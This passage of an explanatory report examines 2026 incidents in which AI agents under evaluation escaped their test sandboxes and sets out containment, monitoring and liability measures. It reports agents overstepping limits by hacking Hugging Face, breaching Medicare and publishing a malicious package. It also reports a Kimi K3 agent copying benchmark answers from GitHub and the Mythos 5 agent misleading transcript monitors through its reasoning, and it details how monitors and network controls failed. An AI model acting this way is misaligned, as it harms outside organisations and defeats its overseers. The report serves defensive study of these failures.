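| Effective network access | Open, confirmed by a trial connection | Whether the agent could reach outsiders |
| Permitted targets | Two mailboxes and one cloud folder | Whether the clerk was in scope |
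| Sharing | No other test on the same machine | Whether another run could have sent the email |
| Evidence | Where the transcript and mail log are | Where an investigator should look |

The word "effective" in the fourth row matters because prompts can misstate an agent's access. The agents in Irregular's environment had internet access although their prompts stated otherwise, so a record copied from the prompts would have been wrong. If testers had tried a connection before each run and recorded the result, then once they discovered the fault they could have searched for every run with an open connection, instead of reading transcripts to find out which agents had reached the internet.

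### Whether announcing a test spoils it

An evaluation team may object that a test no longer measures ordinary behaviour once it is labelled as a test. An agent that sees a label such as "evaluation run 37" on its requests may conclude that its actions have no real consequences. The Anthropic experiments on belief and conduct suggest that this belief could make a model more careful or more reckless, so the team could not simply correct for the effect afterwards.

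Testers can avoid much of this by keeping identifying information out of the agent's view. A gateway can record which run a request came from after the request leaves the sandbox, and testers can publish a list of their addresses without changing the prompt. An agent with internet access could still find the list and compare it with its own address. Websites might also treat known test traffic differently, for example by blocking it, and the agent would notice.

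Announcements can change what people do as well. A software maintainer who knows that a contribution comes from a test may examine it more closely or ignore it. This is a serious problem for a study of how unsuspecting people react, though using volunteers who have agreed to unannounced messages would reduce it. The objection hardly applies to the incidents of 2026, because neither Hugging Face nor Medicare was supposed to be part of a test. Telling them the source of the traffic could not have distorted a measurement of their reactions.

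A criminal could also abuse public labels by marking an attack as a harmless evaluation. Source addresses are harder to fake than a line of text, and a victim can ask the contact point to confirm that a run was active. Testers who fear that a public list would influence their results could instead give the list to a national cyber security agency, which would answer questions from victims.

### The dispute over Irregular's account

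Records help outsiders only if the tester discloses enough of them. Irregular's published account of its incidents drew criticism because it gave no total. It described "a handful" of cases and a rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but the rate can't be converted into a count without the number of simulations. It would mean fewer than ten incidents in 100,000 simulations but could mean almost a hundred in a million. The company had earlier declined to say whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

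Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular had offered different explanations for the matching domain name: human oversight, the domain's obscurity and later registration. Irregular proposed rechecking names before each run, among other remedies, but this would directly address only later registration. A dated record of the name check and the domain's registration date would have shown which explanation was right.

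Some of the criticism is less convincing. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures concerned one underlying issue, and also referred to "many different" incidents at several organisations. Both statements could be true, because the second seems to be about the wider industry, though Woodward found them contradictory. Irregular also said in its post that it had notified affected third parties, but not whom or when. The Record incorrectly reported that the post did not say whether it had notified them.

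The UK AI Security Institute's report shows that a tester can disclose much more than Irregular did. It named the models, counted the unsanctioned actions and gave the times when staff detected them. OpenAI went further in one respect by letting METR and Redwood Research work on its premises, so people outside the company saw part of the evidence. Irregular has to protect its customers' secrets as well as its own, which may explain some of the vagueness. But the number and dates of the incidents would have revealed little about any customer's model.

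### Dividing responsibility

Responsibility is easiest to divide by asking what each organisation could have done differently.

| Organisation | What it controls | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, its safeguards and often the prompt | Anthropic's prompts set no boundary on where to look |
| Evaluation contractor | The test environment and its network | Irregular's environment had an internet connection by mistake |
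| Institute | The scope and conditions of its own tests | UK AISI gave agents internet access without rules for using it |
| Infrastructure supplier | The security of the software or service it provides | The package service had flaws unknown to its maker |

One organisation can have several of these roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the models, designed the environment and ran the evaluation, so it could not pass much responsibility to a contractor. JFrog, which makes the package software, had to repair the flaws the agents found, but OpenAI had decided to rely on that software as part of the barrier between its agents and the internet. Modal's role was smaller still, since the agents broke into its customer's application, not its platform.

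The developer may not take part in the test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, an American firm, ran the test with benchmark software from UK AISI. An approved list meant for package maintenance also allowed access to GitHub, where the agent found the answers and copied them. Frontier's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped this. That may be true, but Moonshot had no control over the approved list, which Frontier could have changed.

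The organisation that runs a test should answer to victims first, because it can stop the run and has the records. It can then try to recover its costs from a developer or supplier that contributed to the harm. It would be unfair to free developers of all responsibility, because a developer knows more than any contractor about how its model behaves, and a contractor cannot prepare for a tendency the developer has not disclosed. When a developer and a contractor design a test together, as Anthropic and Irregular did, victims should be able to approach either of them.

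Website owners remain partly responsible for security. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, and Irregular noted that the domain its customers' models attacked lacked common protections. Investing in protection is sensible advice for dealing with criminals, but poor protection does not give a tester permission to enter a system.

### What contracts and the law say

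The contracts between the laboratories and their evaluators are not public, so outsiders do not know how they divide liability. SC Media's commentary says that most incident clauses cover only the customer's own test, for example when a tester exposes that customer's data. It recommends that evaluators have a duty to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test, and that customers have the right to ask which of their past runs used it. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July, five days after Anthropic had identified its own. Such a clause could have set a deadline for notifying OpenAI.

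OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, stop conditions and notification. Irregular wants the parties to settle beforehand how they will share transcripts and other evidence. Such agreements could speed up an investigation, but victims are not parties to them. For instance, a contractor's promise to cover a laboratory's losses does not by itself give the owner of a hacked website a claim against either company.

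Victims therefore depend on general law, which legislators wrote with human intruders in mind. The central offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Schneier asks why nobody is applying the Act to the attack on Hugging Face. One obstacle is the intent requirement, because a court cannot convict an agent and its operators can argue that they meant it to attack only a simulated target. That argument is weaker if they had seen earlier warnings and let the run continue.

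According to ImmuniWeb, a security company, California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A victim still has to show that the defendant is liable. ImmuniWeb considers it unsettled whether the evaluation company, the laboratory or both owe the main legal duty to the organisations that Irregular's tests affected.

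Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit in a US federal court, it may have to preserve relevant agent logs. If it carelessly loses logs that can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side, according to ComplexDiscovery. The most severe penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

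It is unclear whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later reported that the agent had broken no current law. It also said the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which explains why there was no prosecution but does not establish that the access was legal.

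Reporting was also largely voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In September, OpenAI had set itself a deadline of six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. These deadlines apply to public statements, but a victim needs to be told sooner and may want publication delayed. The head of cyber security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

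On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The legislation, which the government plans to introduce in 2027, would let a new regulator impose significant penalties. The government is also considering making it an offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which could remove the need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. Companies that report promptly would receive some protection from penalties, but the government has not yet said what counts as prompt.

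## What containment requires

Containment consists of the measures that keep a run's effects within its scope even when the agent tries something unforeseen. These measures apply before an agent reaches somebody's systems, while fines and reporting duties take effect afterward. A test is contained if its effects would stay within scope when the agent misjudges its situation, and also when any one control fails. The scope may include live actions. For example, an email to the testers' own mailbox is acceptable if the agent could not have sent it to anyone else.

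The agent's good behaviour does not count as a control under this standard. UK AISI concluded from its July incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Training and a clear scope statement make such attempts less likely, but testers still have to plan for them. Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, so one mistake there was enough to break containment.

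### Why rare incidents add up

Anthropic's first count, in July, can look reassuring. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a laboratory carries out 10,000 similar runs, each with that chance of reaching an outsider. The probability of at least one affected run is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.35,

or roughly 35%. To bring it down to 1%, the laboratory would have to cut the rate to about one in a million, some 40 times lower. It could hardly confirm such a rate by counting, because it would need about three million runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

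This calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent and alike. Four of the six attacked the same organisation in the same scenario, because of the same open connection and coincidence of names. If those four count as one incident, the rate halves and the probability over 10,000 runs falls to about 19%.

The average also mixes very different set-ups. All the incidents happened in environments built by one contractor, where the internet was open by mistake. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had used such environments (an invented figure), the rate there would have been 0.6%, and another 200 runs in them would have had a 70% chance of causing at least one incident. In a properly sealed environment, the same models would probably have reached nobody outside it.

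The July figure is also out of date. Anthropic now counts seven runs in four incidents, but the seventh came from transcripts that the first search missed, so it should not be counted with the 141,006. The affected runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the agents far more opportunity than a short test would. In the tests at OpenAI and UK AISI, agents also used notes and accounts that earlier agents left behind, so one agent's success made later successes more likely.

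The 35% therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate but does not predict the risk at another laboratory. That risk depends heavily on the set-up, which testers can change before the first run.

### Before the run

A single failed connection attempt does not show that a sandbox is closed, because one exit can be open while the others are shut. In the office-assistant test, a script inside the sandbox would have to try at least:

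- a direct connection to an outside machine, both by name and by numerical address
- a lookup in DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, since a lookup can itself carry data out
- a request through every permitted service, such as a package cache
- every tool that the harness runs outside the sandbox, including the mail tool

The team should aim these attempts at its own server and check what arrives there, because a request can get out even if the sandbox receives only an error message.

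Such a script covers only the routes its author thought of. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents were on the public internet again. Anthropic therefore asks its outside testers to let the model under test look for ways out too. The model analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, internet access stays off, and the sandbox ideally runs inside a second one. Anthropic recommends testing this way at length, because an evaluation may give the model hundreds or thousands of attempts.

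Testers also need to repeat their checks. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can together create a gap in containment, and Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

Testers should check the fictional names of companies, packages, projects and email domains against real ones, and repeat the check shortly before the run. Similar names are a risk as well as exact matches. In one of Irregular's runs, a model strayed to a site whose name resembled the target's and found credentials there that somebody had posted publicly. Names that nobody owns are also a risk. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published took its name from a fictional company's set-up instructions, which told employees to install software that did not exist.

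Evaluators can avoid much of this work by registering the domain names themselves, so that a stray request reaches their own server. Endings such as ".example" and ".test" are reserved and can never belong to a real company, but an agent is likely to recognise them as signs of a test.

As a last check, someone should carry out the intended solution under the final network rules to confirm that the agent can still complete the task that way. A rule that closes one way out of the test environment may also block a file or program that the solution needs, which would give the agent a reason to look for another way out.

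### Network controls at two layers

Several barriers failed in different ways during OpenAI's July incident. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. That night, a second agent did the same and tried to reach the internet. The isolation from the host had failed, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, bypassing those controls.

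OpenAI now protects high-risk workloads with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. An agent that takes over its own machine may be able to change the rules there, but it should not be able to change the cluster's rules. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, because an agent could otherwise escape through a service that both layers permit.

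Two layers of containment help much more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being open during a test. If the faults are unrelated, both are open in one test in 10,000. If both layers read their rules from the same file, a mistake in that file opens them together, and the chance that both are open can be as high as 1%. Separate rules, software and administrator accounts reduce this risk, though an engineer who misunderstands what the test needs can still configure both layers wrongly.

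### Actions that wait or go elsewhere

Blocking every outgoing action protects outsiders but may also stop the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Testers can handle these actions in other ways.

| Treatment | Where the action goes | What the agent receives | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | A queue until the run has ended | A notice that the action is pending | The agent looks for another route |
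| Redirect | A local sink, a server that accepts whatever arrives | An ordinary confirmation | The agent notices that nobody replies |
| Limit the rate | The real service, a few requests at a time | The real response | One request is enough to cause harm |
| Release after review | The real service, if a reviewer approves | The real response, after a delay | The reviewer approves a harmful action |

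Malware researchers developed these methods long before language models could act as agents. A program that sends spam may behave normally only if it can contact other computers, but letting it do so harms strangers. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for handling this problem, based on six years of development and use. For each connection, the system decides whether to let it through, slow it down, drop it, redirect it, turn it back to a machine inside the system or alter its contents. The researchers start by sending all outgoing traffic to a sink, so that none gets out. After studying what the malware tried to do, they allow only the connections that it needs and that they believe are safe.

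Malware researchers had containment methods but often did not report using them. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 36 papers and found that 71% did not describe their safety precautions.

Agents are harder to contain in this way than most malware. A malicious program usually repeats much of its behaviour, so researchers can learn which connections it needs. An agent may try something new on its hundredth run, so a rule based on the first 99 can allow too much. If every mail server gives identical answers, the agent may also infer that its environment is simulated. A better sink returns varied, plausible answers and occasional errors, but building one takes work.

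A limit on the number of requests would have helped in one of Anthropic's incidents, in which the research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. The same limit would hardly have affected Mythos 5, which needed to publish only one package, or an office assistant that sends one message to the wrong clerk.

For actions like these, a reviewer is more useful. If the office assistant sends one email per run and a person needs two minutes to check it, checking a hundred runs takes more than three hours. In one run, Opus 4.7 took 1,800 actions before it turned to a real company, and nobody could check them all. Review is therefore practical only for the few actions that commit to something outside the evaluation, such as sending, publishing or paying.

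A second model can review some of an agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's coding product has a mode that does this for tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face transcript OpenAI tested. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew beforehand that these transcripts contained an attack, and it does not say how many harmless actions the model would have held up.

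### Monitoring that can stop a run

OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only about a week afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes this to monitoring that failed to alert the researchers conducting the evaluation. An alert on 27 June had reached security responders, but they let the run continue. Alerts therefore have to reach someone who knows the test's scope and has the authority to end the run.

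OpenAI's new system examines the agents' reasoning and actions. According to SiliconANGLE, a first set of classifiers looks for anomalies and passes them to a more advanced set, which notifies researchers. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts go to staff who are on call at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still working on a mechanism to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responded.

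OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length in their reasoning. But a warning does not help if the people who receive it misjudge it, as happened with the June alert.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until two and a half hours later. If the alert was severe enough to fall under the rule announced in August, staff should have paused the run much sooner unless they could dismiss the alert.

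How fast a monitor must be depends on what the agent can do. The agents at Hugging Face needed up to 13 hours to gain control of several clusters, so a response within an hour could have prevented most of the damage. The malicious package from Anthropic's test was online for roughly an hour, and 15 systems installed it. An agent can email a stranger in about a second. OpenAI calls for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and a notification after 30 minutes is too slow for that. Participants in a May NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

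Anthropic's classifier intervenes earlier. It blocks a suspicious tool call before the harness carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. The monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning misled them.

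These tests show that the monitors can recognise incidents Anthropic already knew about. They provide less evidence about whether the monitors would catch a new kind of failure, or how often they would raise false alarms in a security test, where permitted actions also look like attacks. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a real incident, about the highest rate compatible with Irregular's figures, and a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless runs. It would stop about a hundred harmless runs for each real incident. If the agent tended to work most inventively in the runs that were wrongly stopped, the test would also underestimate its capability. Testers can reduce this bias by having a person examine stopped runs and by reporting them separately instead of counting them as failures.

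During training, a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor intervenes may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid creating this incentive.

Tripwires, such as fake credentials and decoy servers, raise fewer false alarms. They have no use in the assigned task, so an agent that touches one has probably left its scope. However, an agent can do harm without touching any of them. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind, along with automated programs that regularly check whether the controls still work.

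### After the run

Some of what an agent starts can continue after its process ends. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to other tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a report on the same workshop. Testers should therefore revoke the run's credentials, and any that the agent created with them, even if the run appears to have gone well.

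Clean-up starts with a list of what the run changed outside the sandbox. The broker, gateway and mail server can supply it if they keep their own logs. The team should save the transcript and a copy of the environment before it resets anything, then close accounts, remove files and withdraw public links. Some of this requires outside help, which UK AISI needed from GitHub. In Anthropic's case, the package registry's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package long before Anthropic knew.

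Affected people need a warning as soon as the team can tell them something useful, even if it does not yet understand the cause. The team can warn them only if somebody looks for incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic later found an even earlier incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

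Before testing resumes, the team has to show that the fault is fixed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes that testers reproduce the original failure where that is safe and show that the revised controls withstand a comparable challenge. OpenAI's experience in July supports this proposal, because agents regained internet access a day after the company resumed cyber evaluations.

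### What OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI changed

The three organisations had different failures, but their reforms are similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No direct or indirect access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached service | None by default in cyber evaluations | Only if staff justify it |
| Isolation | Virtual machines and two layers of network control | Stronger sandboxes, with API keys kept outside | Finer network controls in its cyber ranges |
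| Checks before a run | Regular automated attacks on its own controls | An escape test, and proof that the task is solvable | Proof that the task is solvable by the intended route |
| Monitoring | Alerts to staff, who can stop the run | Automatic blocking, then an alert | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Main application | Its research systems | Its own cyber evaluations and those of outside testers | Its own evaluations |

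Anthropic's rules go furthest in covering other organisations, applying to everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations on that basis. Live internet access is allowed only as an exception when an evaluation needs it, and Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. In August, OpenAI had promised only to review its own rules for outside testing.

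OpenAI describes the most thorough infrastructure changes, which makes sense because the agents in its incident broke through barriers instead of finding an open connection. But its August report often uses phrases such as "is developing" and "is being restricted", so some protections were still plans at that time. UK AISI had the easiest fault to correct, because it had opened the connection on purpose and already used finer controls elsewhere.

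Anthropic also looked for weaknesses in its internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found that models had used various configuration errors. None of these had led to the compromise of an outside system. This suggests that such errors are common even at a large laboratory, and that a second layer of containment often keeps them harmless.

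### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order requires agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

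The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if it broke no written rule. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. Unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders can therefore count as control incidents even if no computer is hacked.

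The practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that operators:

- give agents only the access their tasks need, use infrastructure once where possible, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict approved list
- test their controls and monitors with both people and AI systems
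- place decoys that reveal agents outside their boundaries
- decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it
- preserve the model and its environment for the investigation
- confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart any agent

The agencies also want senior leaders to accept the remaining risk before a run starts or resumes, and independent auditors to examine the controls. They advise designers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This advice is close to the containment standard set out above because it treats attempts to cross the boundary as normal.

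The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker. If a hostile instruction in the supplier's invoice makes the office assistant send files to a stranger, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it as a control incident. The distinction helps in finding the cause, but the stranger receives the files either way, so a test's controls have to work whether or not an attacker caused the action.

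TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the document for addressing laboratories and neglecting the organisations their agents reach. The writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. He puts the true number at more than 80 by his own tally. The criticism goes too far if it means the agencies ignored outsiders, since Eurasia Review notes that they recommend notifying affected parties. A guide for testers also does not have to cover every possible victim.

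His point about monitoring is stronger. The agencies list the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor, but not the accounts and tokens through which agents act. The service that receives a request keeps its own record of which account made it, and an agent that has tampered with its own logs may be unable to change that record.

The practices are voluntary, but they give a customer or regulator a specific list to ask about, which testers did not have in July.

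### The office-assistant test, rebuilt

The original office-assistant test had an open network, a live mail account and a cloud key in plain text. To contain it, the team registers the fictional supplier's domain and checks that no real company has a similar name. It replaces the mail provider with a local server that holds both test mailboxes and sends messages for any other address to a sink. The agent downloads its PDF reader from a mirror. A local storage service receives the invoice, so the test needs no real cloud key. Two layers of network control block all other traffic, and a monitor ends the run if the agent tries to get past them. Finally, a person completes the task in this environment to confirm that the task still works.

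Now the agent opens the invoice that asks customers to write to the accounts department but gives no address. It cannot search the web, so it may reply to the original sender, report the problem or guess an address. If it guesses wrongly, it sees the usual confirmation that the message was sent, but the message goes to the sink instead of the clerk at the real company, and the grader fails the run. If it makes the invoice public, only the team can open the link.

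The new version also tolerates a single fault. If an engineer opens the sandbox's network by mistake, the cluster's controls still block the connection. If the local mail server fails, the mail tool has no other server to use. A message could get out only if several things went wrong together, for example if both network layers were open and the agent registered its own webmail account.

The team does lose information, because it can no longer see whether a real provider would reject the message as spam, how the agent copes with a change to the provider's website, or what a real supplier would reply. Above all, the agent can no longer find a real clerk on the web. The team could add websites for two invented companies with similar names and measure how often the agent confuses them, but it only knows to do this because the live test revealed the mistake, which nobody had anticipated.

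To recover some of this, the team can follow the contained runs with 20 live runs that use a real mail provider, with a person checking every message before release. Suppose the agent addresses 1% of its messages wrongly and the reviewer misses one in 20 of these errors. The chance that at least one misaddressed email gets sent during the live stage is then about 1%, compared with 18% without the reviewer. Twenty runs are enough to show whether the mail tool works with the real service, but too few to measure how often a rare error occurs. The team can estimate that rate from the contained runs.

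### Cost and the burden on small evaluators

Containment requires substantial resources, even at the largest laboratories. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that its additional monitoring requires significant computing power. Anthropic had begun a wider security programme in April, before the incidents came to light. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, but it concedes that the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers.

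A small evaluator has no such reserves. Irregular's short turnarounds leave little time for a long escape test, and a university group may not be able to pay for a second model that reads every action. Eurasia Review warns that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and report dangerous failures. That would be a loss, because outside testers have less reason than developers to overlook a model's faults.

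The most effective measures are among the least demanding. Cutting off the network takes less work than monitoring an open one, and a small team can check names, write a scope statement and test the exits in an afternoon. Live monitoring and on-call reviewers take more resources, and they matter most when a test needs real services or when the agent is capable enough to break out of a closed sandbox. The requirements can therefore reasonably rise with the agent's access and capability. A team without the resources to supervise live access should run only closed tests.

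Developers' deadlines also contribute to the problem. If a laboratory wants results in three days, it should supply a checked environment or accept fewer runs. OpenAI intends to contribute to Irregular's promised white paper on best practices. Shared templates would spare each small team from working out its own rules.

Eurasia Review also suggests shared evaluation facilities. Laboratories would split the cost of strong isolation and round-the-clock staff, but one mistake could affect all of them. Irregular's environment was in effect a shared facility, and one faulty scenario affected several laboratories. A shared facility would need its own outside checks, and its users should still test the exits themselves before each evaluation.
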